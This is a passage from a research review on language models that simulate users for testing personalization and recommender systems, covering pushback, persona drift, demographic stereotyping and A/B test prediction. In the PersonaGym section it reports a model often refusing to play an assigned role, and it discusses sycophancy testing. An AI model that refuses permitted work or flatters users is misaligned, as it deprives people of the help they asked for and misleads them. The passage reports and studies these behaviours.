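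A more detailed persona made the oversharing worse. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real users' patterns of disclosure, where 0 means identical. With the generic persona of "a human user", the distance was between 50 and 58 for the three models they prompted. With a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, it rose to between 78 and 92. This is a serious problem for tests of personalization, because a simulated user needs a persona to be distinctive, and the model tends to recite that persona.

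Real users also object to what an assistant tells them, and a simulated user should object for similar reasons. This is especially important in tests of sycophancy, which increased with personalized training in PRISM-X. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated users' replies in 1,777 WildChat conversations, selected because the assistant had clearly disagreed with or endorsed the user's view. The simulated user read the same conversation as the real user before writing the next message.

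Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 percent of disagreements and 8.2 percent of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, pushed back after 27.1 percent of each. Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 58.1 percent of the time when a model judge considered an endorsed view false, and 16.2 percent when the judge considered it correct. For real users, the figures were 12.2 and 7.2 percent.

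Luna often disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, replying in the user's place, explained why it was wrong. In a test of sycophancy, such a simulated user would penalize an assistant for endorsing a mistaken belief that most real users would be glad to see confirmed, so the test would underestimate how much real users reward flattery.

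The size of Luna's error depends on the definition of pushback. After a disagreement, Luna often restated its request, with openings like "I meant". If every such message counted as pushback, Luna's response to disagreement would be about as strong as real users'. Huang estimates that around half of these messages were disguised insistence, which would leave a gap of 5 to 8 percentage points. Models did all the labelling, and people might label the messages differently.

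Other simulated users came closer. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4 percent of disagreements and 23.6 percent of endorsements. It distinguished between the two at least as clearly as people do, but objected about twice as often. A simulator can match people's sensitivity to disagreement but not their overall rate of objection, or the reverse, so a developer has to check both. Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

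### Attempts to build a more faithful user

If simulated users are too polite and helpful, an obvious remedy is to prompt them differently. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 τ-bench tasks. In a new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

The simulator's score on the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages dropped from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent. Signs of emotion became rarer despite the instruction, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one small trial, and another prompt might do better, but it shows that correcting one habit can make others worse.

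Instructions can also produce caricatures. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that when τ-bench described a customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was upset. They replaced such descriptions with 7,275 profiles based on real WildChat users. Each profile pairs instructions with examples from the user's own messages, which show the model how far to take each instruction. For example, the profile of someone who writes "hmm" while thinking includes the message "hmm i think the older people".

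A GPT-4o judge decided whether 600 simulated conversations matched the real ones on each of five qualities. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Most of the matches without profiles were on technical knowledge, which matched 93 percent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four qualities, which concern personality and style, the average match rate rose sharply, from about 7 to 33 percent, but the judge still found a mismatch two thirds of the time.

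Zhu and colleagues took more care than Dou and colleagues to keep the test conversation out of the profile. They removed all examples taken from that conversation but kept the instructions, which could still describe it. If a user had only one conversation, the instructions must have come from it.

On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the profiles made the tasks realistically harder. For example, a customer who demanded a refund in capitals led the agent to cancel a booking when the task called for compensation. But the comparison was only between simulated users, so the lower success rate is not necessarily more accurate. The largest drop on retail tasks, 15.5 points, came from a model that the researchers say ignored the persona instructions. Without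 that model, the average drop would be about 1 point on retail tasks and 5 on airline tasks.

A more thorough approach is to train a model on real users' messages, so that it learns to write as a user instead of as an assistant. UserLM, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned this way from WildChat. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it was closest to real users on most measures. On feedback, its distance from them was 6.7, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted models. UserLM had some advantage because many of the test conversations also came from WildChat.

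On τ-bench, however, UserLM scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It put almost twice as many names, order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. HumanLM, another specialized model, scored 46.9. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions, and small models trained to imitate casual chat do this poorly. In personalization benchmarks, a simulated user has to both sound like a person and keep to a particular persona. Training for persona consistency addresses only the second requirement, and even a perfectly consistent user can be far too helpful.

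Most of these models learn what users write, but users often don't say what they think of an answer. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate real WildChat conversations with what the user probably thought of each answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. By Gemini's count, users criticized the answer in 14 percent of their replies and praised it in 1 percent. The researchers then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to write a private evaluation of the answer before each user message.

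To test the ratings, the researchers had the models read SimulatorArena's real conversations and compared each model's average rating of a conversation with the participant's. Training raised the correlation from 0.244 to 0.384 for the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. For the largest, with 27 billion, training raised it from 0.343 to 0.383, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because these correlations are over single conversations, they measure something close to individual accuracy, but the models only had to judge conversations that people had already held.

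With the training, all three model sizes performed about equally, although larger models did better without it, so the training may mainly help small models catch up. Another possible limit is that the private evaluations were Gemini's guesses about what users thought. A model trained on them may repeat Gemini's mistakes, and WildChat's users never supplied ratings that could correct them.

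## Tests of whether a simulated user stays the same person

A language model that plays a particular user may stop playing them partway through a conversation. A simulated patient with depression may turn cheerful after one sympathetic reply, and a simulated student who prefers lectures may agree to whatever method the teacher suggests. Researchers call this persona drift. In a test of personalization, drift can hide an assistant's mistakes. If Ana, a simulated user who doesn't eat meat, accepts a chicken recipe, an assistant that forgot her diet may score as well as one that remembered it.

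Researchers detect drift by comparing a simulated user's messages with its written persona, with its own earlier messages, or with what it writes when they run the same test again. These checks are cheap because they don't involve real people, but for the same reason a simulated user can pass all of them without resembling any real person.

### Agreement with the written persona

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for this. GPT-4o wrote 200 personas, picked settings that suited each one, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, and wrote 50 questions per persona. The questions cover five tasks: choosing an action, justifying an action, talking the way the persona would, answering direct questions about its traits, and staying civil when provoked. Two model judges score each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for every score. The average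 is the tested model's PersonaScore.

Eight of the ten models tested scored between 4.36 and 4.51. GPT-4.1 tied with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model, at 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily better at playing personas, but the test may be too easy to show a difference. Claude 3 Haiku came last with 3.64, largely because it often refused to play a role.

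Five people also rated answers from three of the models. Their overall scores had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the judges' scores. On direct questions about the persona, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, depending on which model had answered. In one case, the judges gave three models 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0 for their portrayals of a young London writer, while people gave them 2, 2 and 3 because the answers didn't sound like a writer's. The civility task rewards inoffensive replies, so a model that faithfully played a hot-tempered person would lose points.

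*PersonaArena* (2026), a later benchmark, replaces the questions with scenes. The tested model plays the main character, another model plays everyone else, and a panel of three model judges scores the performance. Scenes give a persona more chances to drift. *Beyond Recall* (2026) criticizes PersonaGym because a system can keep up a persona's voice without anticipating what the person would decide. The same objection applies to PersonaArena and any other test of this kind.

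### Contradictions within a conversation

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three scores, all based on a model judge that marks a pair of texts 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. One, prompt-to-line consistency, is the share of a simulated user's messages that fit its persona. Another, line-to-line consistency, compares every message after the first with all the earlier ones, and a message gets a 0 if it contradicts any of them.

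Suppose the simulated Ana writes five messages. She asks for dinner ideas, says she doesn't eat meat, asks for something quick, says the roast chicken sounds perfect, and finally says that as a vegetarian she would rather have the curry. Only the fourth message conflicts with her persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 4/5, or 0.8. Line-to-line consistency is only 2/4, or 0.5, because the fourth message contradicts the second, and the fifth contradicts the fourth even though it fits her persona.

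Q&A consistency is a test for slower changes. A model writes questions about the persona, such as "Does Ana eat meat?", and after each message answers them from the conversation so far. The score is the share of these answers that match the persona. The test can catch a simulated patient who is supposed to avoid crowds but gradually comes to like parties, even if no two messages contradict each other. It might also reward oversharing, because the model can't tell whether Ana eats meat until she mentions her diet.

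Abdulhai and colleagues had three small models play a chat partner, a student and a patient in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. As a chat partner, Llama 8B almost never contradicted itself (0.99 for line-to-line consistency), but nearly four in ten of its messages conflicted with its persona (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency). As a patient, it scored below 0.7 on both measures.

Other researchers have tested whether a persona stays the same when the task or conversation partner changes. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) compares the same persona across repeated runs and across surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations. Models were more consistent in structured tasks and when they had more context, which suggests that a persona may be less stable in open conversation than it looks in a questionnaire. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025),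 judges tried to infer a model's assigned personality from its dialogues, and the results depended heavily on which models were talking to each other. A simulated user might therefore keep to its persona with one assistant but not with another, which would distort a ranking of the two.

### Training a simulated user not to drift

Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make Llama 3.1 8B more consistent. The model held whole conversations, and the reward was a judge's score of each message for prompt-to-line consistency. Consistency rose by 58.5 percent for the chat partner, 20.6 percent for the student and 37.6 percent for the patient. These relative gains would raise the model's earlier scores to roughly 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The improvement persisted in longer conversations.

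The model was evaluated with the same kind of score it had trained on, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The researchers report that human ratings of ten conversations also showed improvement, but the reward depends on what counts as inconsistent, and people don't agree well on that. The paper's tables give an average kappa of 0.30 between human raters and 0.55 between raters and the judge, while its text gives 0.06 and 0.40. In either case, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

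Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the training can also penalize reasonable changes. A patient whom therapy helps should sound different by the end of a conversation. If every message has to fit the opening description, the simulated patient learns to stay ill, and good and bad therapists will appear equally useless. Similarly, a simulated Ana who can never come to like a longer recipe can't be used to test whether an assistant can introduce her to something new.

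### Consistent but wrong

Suppose the real Ana wants short answers about work but long ones about her health, while her persona describes her only as liking short answers. She asks seven questions about work and three about health, and each time chooses between a short answer and a long one.

A simulated Ana who always picks the short answer is perfectly consistent. She fits her persona, never contradicts herself, and makes the same choices on every run. But she matches the real Ana in only seven of ten choices, and the three she gets wrong are the ones where an assistant that adapts to context would have pleased the real Ana most.

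Another simulated Ana picks the long answer for all three health questions and, by mistake, for one work question. It matches the real Ana's choices nine times out of ten. But four of its ten choices conflict with the written persona, so its prompt-to-line consistency is only 0.6. A developer who selected simulators by consistency would keep the other one, which matches the real Ana less often.

Real people are also inconsistent, as PRISM-X participants were when their favorites differed between ratings and rankings. Whether a simulated user should copy this inconsistency depends on its purpose. It predicts a single choice best by always giving the person's most likely answer. But if it is used to estimate how often an assistant will please someone who prefers short answers 80 percent of the time, it should sometimes choose the long one, because always choosing the short one would make the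 preference look absolute.

### Recognizing a real person's words

Measuring a simulated user's accuracy requires a real person for comparison. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models samples of someone's writing and asked which of four replies that person had written next. The samples averaged 15 posts from a Chinese microblog or 30 Telegram messages. The paper also tested models on characters from eight novels, giving them a profile and earlier lines for each character. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

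| Model | Microblog | Telegram | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9% | 41.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 84.4% | 90.2% |

The high scores for novels and Telegram may have little to do with how well the models represent the person. Models wrote the wrong options for the novels and apparently for Telegram too, so a tested model could score well by picking the one reply written by a human. The novels were probably also in the tested models' training data. The microblog is the best test of the three because its wrong options were other people's real replies. But it was still easier than real use, because the researchers selected cases where the person's history was more similar to the true reply than to the alternatives.

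The human baseline also came from people other than the microblog users being simulated. Three annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions and were right 64 percent of the time on average, or 66 percent by majority vote. GPT-5 was right 60 percent of the time, and on 50 questions its gap from the majority vote is three answers. Du and colleagues originally described the models in their abstract as considerably below the human baseline, but they left that sentence out of the abstract when the paper appeared at an ACL conference in 2026. The true human ceiling is how often the users would choose their own reply again, which is unknown.

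Writing replies, as a simulated user must do in a conversation, proved harder than recognizing them. When models wrote their own microblog replies, a GPT-5 judge found them a better match for the person than the three wrong options in at most 38.7 percent of cases.

### Personas made of demographics

Many simulators are given far less information about a person than 15 posts contain. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models only a survey respondent's demographic details and asked them to predict the person's answers. The respondents came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, and from 63 countries in the World Values Survey. The GSS details included political views and party.

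The study doesn't measure how often respondents would repeat their own answers, so it has no human ceiling. It compares language models with a lookup table, built from half of the respondents, that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the GSS, the table correctly predicted the other respondents' answers 58.9 percent of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8 percent and the best model scored 27.7 percent.

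The table had an advantage because it contained thousands of real answers to the questions it was predicting. Chen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the models add no information about individuals. To show that, they would have to combine a model's guess with the table and see whether the predictions improved. Still, a developer who has such survey data would do better to use the table.

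The models again predicted averages much more accurately than individual answers. When the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the models came close to reproducing the overall distribution of Americans' answers.

Demographic personas also produce stereotypes. Suppose 6 of 10 liberals and 4 of 10 conservatives agree with a statement. Politics then explains 4 percent of the variation in their answers (eta-squared). If every simulated liberal agrees and every simulated conservative disagrees, politics explains 100 percent. The overall average is still correct, because half of each sample agrees, and 12 of the 20 simulated people give the same answer as the real person, which is the most anyone could expect from knowing only people's politics.

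A model that has to give one best answer will exaggerate group differences even if its estimates for each group are accurate. Asking for probabilities instead removes this cause, but the models still exaggerated. With that prompt, demographics typically explained about 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B than in people's. In one of the more extreme cases, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. Larger models were no better, and Sonnet stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

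In a personalization benchmark, such users would reward an assistant for tailoring its answers to their politics or education, even when real people with the same background want different things. PersonaLens may have this problem because a model invented its users' tastes after seeing their real demographics.

### The effect of wording

A simulated user's answers can be stable when researchers repeat a prompt but not when they reword or reorder it. When Chen and colleagues ran identical General Social Survey prompts twice, 1.1 percent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 percent of Haiku's changed. When they reversed the order of the answer options, about 10 percent changed for both models. Rewriting the list of demographic details as a sentence changed about 9 percent of answers. A consistency test that only repeats the same prompt would miss most of this instability.

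Leaving out the persona can matter even more. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to answer companies' design questions. In one study, simulated clients preferred, by 17 percentage points, a contract with revised payment and liability terms to one with only revised liability terms. Without personas, they preferred the second contract by 16 points, although other differences between the prompts may have contributed to the reversal.

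In another of their studies, simulated medical specialists reviewed a patient's record for a clinical trial. The association between a specialist's profession and what they prioritized was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it almost disappeared without the personas. The personas had a strong effect, but the researchers had no human reviewers to show whether that effect is realistic. Real pharmacists and pathologists may differ less sharply in their priorities.

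### Whether richer data closes the gap

Defenders of simulation argue that many of these failures come from poor methods. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of simulating research participants, points out that most studies have used only a small fraction of the techniques that can improve accuracy. One of its suggestions is to have the model predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person, so that it gives fewer answers meant merely to please.

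*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the defenders. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The repeat answers measure how consistent people are with themselves, which provides the human ceiling that the other studies lack.

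Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the university's account of the first version, reported that the agents matched participants' GSS answers 85 percent as accurately as participants matched their own. This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, and it makes the agents look better than they are. Always giving the most common answer would score 75 percent by the same measure (59.3 / 79.5, using figures from the revised study). The last column of the table gives a stricter measure, how far a simulation gets from the score of that simple rule toward the participants' own consistency. The results are from the revised study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 except where noted.

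| Information about the person | Accuracy on the GSS | Progress toward the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 79% |
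| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Richer data clearly helped. Even paragraphs that people wrote about themselves gave the model almost no useful information about their other opinions, which is a concern for personalization benchmarks because their personas are often about that long. The type of data also seems to matter more than the ability to imitate people. A conventional statistical model that used no language model reached 72.6 percent from demographics and survey answers, though it had to be trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

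Richer data also made the simulated people less stereotyped and less artificially consistent. With demographics alone, their attitudes matched their ideology too closely, and their answers to different questions were too strongly related. Adding the interview and survey closed about 60 percent of the gap with real people on both measures.

Two hours of self-description helped the model predict participants' stated attitudes but did not improve its predictions in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 when participants played again. The simulated players also remained more rational than the real ones.

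Records of past decisions may work better when the new decisions are similar. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a person's past answers about privacy into a short persona and revise it until it predicted those answers well. The personas predicted answers to new questions with up to 87 percent accuracy, and they beat a model without personal data by 6 to 17 percentage points across five datasets. They also reproduced the overall results of other surveys conducted a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade. A persona can therefore become inaccurate even if the simulator follows it perfectly.

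More information is not always better, however. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built simulated copies of more than 2,000 people and tested them in 19 domains. The copies captured relative differences between people but struggled to predict individuals precisely, and richer descriptions pushed the copies' answers toward progressive views. Developers who add detail to a persona therefore still need to check its answers against those of real people.

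For personalization, the closest equivalent to Fawaz and colleagues' data would be a long record of how someone reacted to an assistant's earlier answers. There is little evidence so far on whether such a record helps. SimulatorArena's profiles came from the same conversations they were used to reproduce, and the eight past judgments per person in PERSONAJUDGE helped only a little. A longer record might help more, since eight judgments are very little data compared with a two-hour interview.

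## Simulated users checked against clicks, purchases and live recommender tests

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or articles to show each person, are among the oldest and most widely used forms of personalization. Streaming services, shops and news sites keep long records of how each customer responded to past recommendations, such as by clicking, buying or closing the page. Researchers can therefore check simulated users against what people did, without having to ask them.

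### What a log leaves out

A log of past behavior covers only the items the system showed. If a film service has shown Ana only comedies, its log has no data on how she reacts to thrillers. The usual offline test compares a new recommender's suggestions with the items users chose in the past, so it would count suggesting a thriller to Ana as a mistake even if she would have loved it.

Offline tests are even less suited to conversational recommenders. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) points out that more than 80 percent of the cases in ReDial, a widely used collection of conversations about films, have only one answer marked as correct. But someone who asks for a good thriller would usually be happy with any of several.

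A more reliable method is the A/B test. A service randomly assigns each visitor to version A or version B of a page or program, then compares how often the two groups click, buy or return. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. But an A/B test can take weeks and needs many visitors. Recommender researchers turned to simulation because a simulated user can react to items missing from the log without weeks of testing or many real visitors.

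### A simulation that improved live results

*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) builds simulated users from people's histories. A language model reads up to 50 items that a person has watched or rated and proposes five personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. The model then plays each persona and rates some of the person's own items and some that other people chose. The persona whose ratings best separate the two sets becomes the simulated user. It browses recommendations four at a time, rates what it looks at, and either turns the page or leaves. When it leaves, it answers questions about its satisfaction.

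Bougie and Watanabe, who work at Woven by Toyota, tested SimUSER on a private dataset of 55 past A/B tests of food recommendations. Success was measured by the average number of pages people visited. SimUSER's estimates correlated more closely with the real results than those of two earlier simulators.

The researchers then used the simulated users to choose settings for a recommender. For comparison, they also chose settings with nDCG@10, an offline score that rewards a recommender for placing the items a user really chose near the top of its first ten suggestions. They report these live results:

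| Settings | Pages visited | Likes | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 3.21 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| Chosen by nDCG@10 | 3.26 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| Chosen by simulated users | 3.87 | 5.80 | 4.09 |

Using the offline score led to almost no improvement, while the settings chosen by simulation raised the number of pages by 21 percent and satisfaction by 7 percent. This evidence is valuable because it tests the decision the simulation led to, not just how closely simulated behavior resembles real behavior.

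Still, this evidence comes from one decision at one service. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of live users or a margin of error, or explain how the researchers measured their satisfaction. The number of pages viewed is also an ambiguous measure of success, since people may turn the page because nothing on it appealed to them.

### A rank correlation of 0.97

*LLMEvalRec* (Ma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive correlation, an average rank correlation of 0.97 between recommenders' scores on simulated clicks and their scores on real ones. The researchers, who work at Amazon, gave simulated readers 1,000 reading histories from MIND, a public dataset of news clicks, and had them click through a simulated week of news. They then scored each recommender by how well it predicted the simulated clicks and how well it predicted the real clicks in MIND.

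That figure covers only four recommenders, which the researchers picked because they were among the best and the worst on the real data. The simulated readers still did much better than two simpler simulators on the same four. Random clicking had a correlation of −0.05, and a rule that clicked on stories similar to earlier ones had 0.4.

However, the paper gives scores for nine recommenders in all. The rank correlation calculated from these scores, averaged over the paper's four accuracy measures, is about 0.9 for the chosen four but only about 0.5 for all nine. The simulated readers always put the two best recommenders at the top, but their ranking of the other seven on nDCG@10 had a slightly negative correlation with the real ranking (−0.29).

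The simulated readers were also poor at predicting individual clicks. In the best version, 20 percent of their clicks matched a click by the real reader, and they found 30 percent of the real clicks. Their overall accuracy was 83 percent. It can be calculated from these figures that real readers clicked on only about 9 percent of the stories, so a simulator that never clicked would have been more accurate, at about 91 percent.

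Ma and colleagues also compared two recommenders in a week-long live test with fewer than 1,000 internal users. People clicked on 3.84 percent of one recommender's stories and 2.92 percent of the other's. The simulation had also ranked the recommender with the higher click rate first, but a random choice between two systems would be right half the time.

In a further test on data from real customers, the simulation ranked three recommenders correctly, which would happen by chance one time in six. But it greatly exaggerated one difference. On one accuracy measure, one recommender scored twice as high as another with simulated readers but only 5 percent higher with real ones.

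### Recommenders that hold a conversation

Researchers have doubted simulated users in this field almost from the start. In 2024, Se-eun Yoon and colleagues had language models play people asking for recommendations, and found that the models deviated systematically from real people. For example, the models were too positive unless prompted to be picky. For this reason, Bougie and Watanabe later gave each of their simulated users a level of pickiness.

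Bernard and Balog tested whether simulated users could rank nine conversational film recommenders. They used 467 conversations with real users, who had reported whether they were satisfied or frustrated. The best recommender satisfied 52 percent of its users and the worst 2 percent. Two simulated users then had up to 200 conversations with each recommender. One was a modern version of the agenda-based simulator, which works through a list of things to say, and the other was a prompted language model.

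The researchers scored each conversation by the number of recommendations the user accepted per turn. The table shows how well several rankings matched the ranking by real users' satisfaction.

| Basis of the ranking | Kendall's tau with real satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Offline accuracy from earlier research | 0.07 |
| Accepted recommendations, agenda-based user | 0.14 |
| Accepted recommendations, language model | 0.37 |
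| Accepted recommendations, real users | 0.78 |

The language model did better than the offline score, but the correlation still fell by about half when simulated conversations replaced real ones. A random ranking of the nine systems would do as well as the language model roughly one time in ten.

Its success came from ranking the two recommenders with the most satisfied users at the top and the one with the fewest at the bottom. The other six form 15 pairs, and it ordered only three of those pairs as real users did. The agenda-based simulator made a more obvious mistake, giving its highest score to the recommender that satisfied only 2 percent of real users. Each recommender had only about 50 real conversations, so the true order of the middle six is also uncertain.

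Bernard and Balog suggest that the language model could already be used to compare versions of the same recommender. Their results include four such pairs, each made up of two versions of one design trained on different datasets. According to the published scores, the simulated user agreed with real users on two of the four pairs, no better than chance.

### What shoppers felt at the time

A simulated user might do better if it learned from real shoppers. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes as if shopping for themselves. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad recommender that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched with incomplete information. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each turn. *Controllable User Simulation*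 (2026) describes a second dataset collected the same way.

These records show how much a transcript leaves out. A model judge's estimates of satisfaction had a Kendall's tau of only 0.165 with the shoppers' own ratings. Human outsiders who read the conversations did no better, at 0.155, yet they agreed with the judge at 0.579. A researcher who validated the judge against outside annotators, as PersonaLens did with its own judge, would conclude that it worked fairly well, even though the judge and the annotators both matched the shoppers' ratings poorly.

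Meshi and colleagues then compared three simulated shoppers. One used only a prompt, one also received three similar real conversations as examples at each turn, and one had further training on the real data. None of them sounded real. A classifier trained to recognize simulated conversations was right 99 percent of the time, and even a program that looked only at words and word pairs was right 92 percent of the time.

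Benchmarks exist to test new systems, so it matters more how a simulated user reacts to a system unlike those in its data. The researchers gave two of the simulated shoppers real conversations with the good recommender only, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer suggestions, much as real shoppers had. The shopper that relied on a prompt adapted less realistically.

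This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a new recommender is much worse than an old one. It is less relevant to personalization, because these simulated shoppers imitated shoppers in general. Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they favored realism over control of who the simulated user is, so a developer could not set one of these simulators to shop as Ana.

### Customers who cannot walk away

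In most benchmarks, including τ-bench and PersonaLens, the instructions give the simulated user a goal to pursue, so it can't abandon it partway through. Real people may decide that they don't want a new keyboard after all, or that choosing a film this way is too much trouble.

Paid participants who play a customer have the same limitation, so comparing simulated users with them cannot reveal the problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and real customers, who were parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of these chats.

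Chen stopped a sample of 374 chats at up to three points each. At each point, a language model wrote the parent's next message from the parent's profile and the real conversation so far. Chen then used a second prompt to rate both the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). If the real parent wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulated one asked "How much?" (3), the difference was 3.

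Simulated messages averaged 0.40 steps too high for parents who never paid and 0.09 steps too high for those who did. Among the parents who never paid, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. Only 21.9 percent of the real messages showed the parent considering the purchase, compared with 40.1 percent of the simulated ones. The simulation didn't produce false purchases, but it made parents who were losing interest appear to be considering the purchase.

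For eventual buyers, the simulator's average was nearly right, but its share of messages in the "considering" category was 13 points too high. Chen's claim that the simulator reproduced these buyers almost exactly is therefore too generous.

Telling the simulated parent that it may be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the bias to 0.10 for non-buyers, but buyers now came out 0.19 steps too low. Chen concludes that the instruction mostly moved the error from one group to the other.

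Some of that pattern is unavoidable, however. Suppose two parents have had identical chats so far. One now writes "Busy" and never pays, while the other asks about the price and pays the next day. Nothing in the shared chat distinguishes them, so even a perfect simulator given only that chat would make non-buyers too interested on average and buyers not interested enough. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The bias across both groups is better evidence, and the instruction reduced it from 0.24 to −0.04.

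A more serious flaw is that the simulator responds too favorably to sales tactics. After the agent promoted the service, 75 percent of simulated messages showed the parent considering it, compared with 45 percent of real ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 5 and 4 percent. The simulated figures come from the version without the extra instruction. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to push harder than real people will tolerate.

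The study covers a single service, and a model assigned all the labels. The method also can't cover silence, because each comparison needs a real message. Customers who stop answering are probably the hardest to simulate.

*RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user that rates each reply and can end the conversation, either when it is satisfied or after repeated unsatisfactory recommendations. Huawei used it to develop a food assistant. The researchers support its ratings by showing that they stay consistent when a different language model runs the simulation. This makes the ratings repeatable, but real users might still leave much earlier than simulated ones.

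### Predicting the result of an A/B test

A simulation that could predict the results of A/B tests would save companies a lot of time. *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that companies abandon 70 to 80 percent of proposed tests because too few people visit the page. The paper's system, developed at ETH Zurich and Adobe, generates personas, shows each one screenshots of both versions of a page, and asks which version better serves a goal such as donations. It picked the winner in 67 percent of 47 past tests, and in 83 percent of the cases where it was most confident.

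Simulated visitors can also use a working website instead of judging screenshots, as in *AgentA/B* (2025). *SimGym* (2026) compares simulated and real visitors to 50 online shops. The simulation correctly predicted whether a change would make people add more or fewer products to their carts in 77 percent of cases, and its estimates correlated at 0.55 with the size of the real changes.

Two studies come from researchers at Amazon. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests. It used 1,000 simulated customers per test, each modeled on a real customer who had taken part in that test. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used 935 personas that a model wrote from anonymized records of shopping behavior. Each persona saw both versions of a design and rated them from 1 to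 10.

| Study | Outcome | Tests | Correct direction | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieder and colleagues | The goal of each webpage | 47 | 67% | 50% (coin toss) |
| *SimGym* | Products added to carts | 50 | 77% | 51% (simulated visitor told only the product) |
| Hut and Masoero | Clicks | 67 | 70% | 50% (coin toss) |
| Benomar and colleagues | Clicks | 20 | 75% | 45% (one answer from a model without a persona) |
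| Benomar and colleagues | Subscriptions | 20 | 80% | 65% (one answer from a model without a persona) |

All five results beat their baselines, but a coin toss is an easy baseline to beat. If new designs had won 60 percent of a company's past tests, a rule that always chose the new design would be right 60 percent of the time. The samples are also small. With 47 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval around 67 percent runs from about 53 to 79 percent, and the personas' advantage in predicting subscriptions amounts to three tests.

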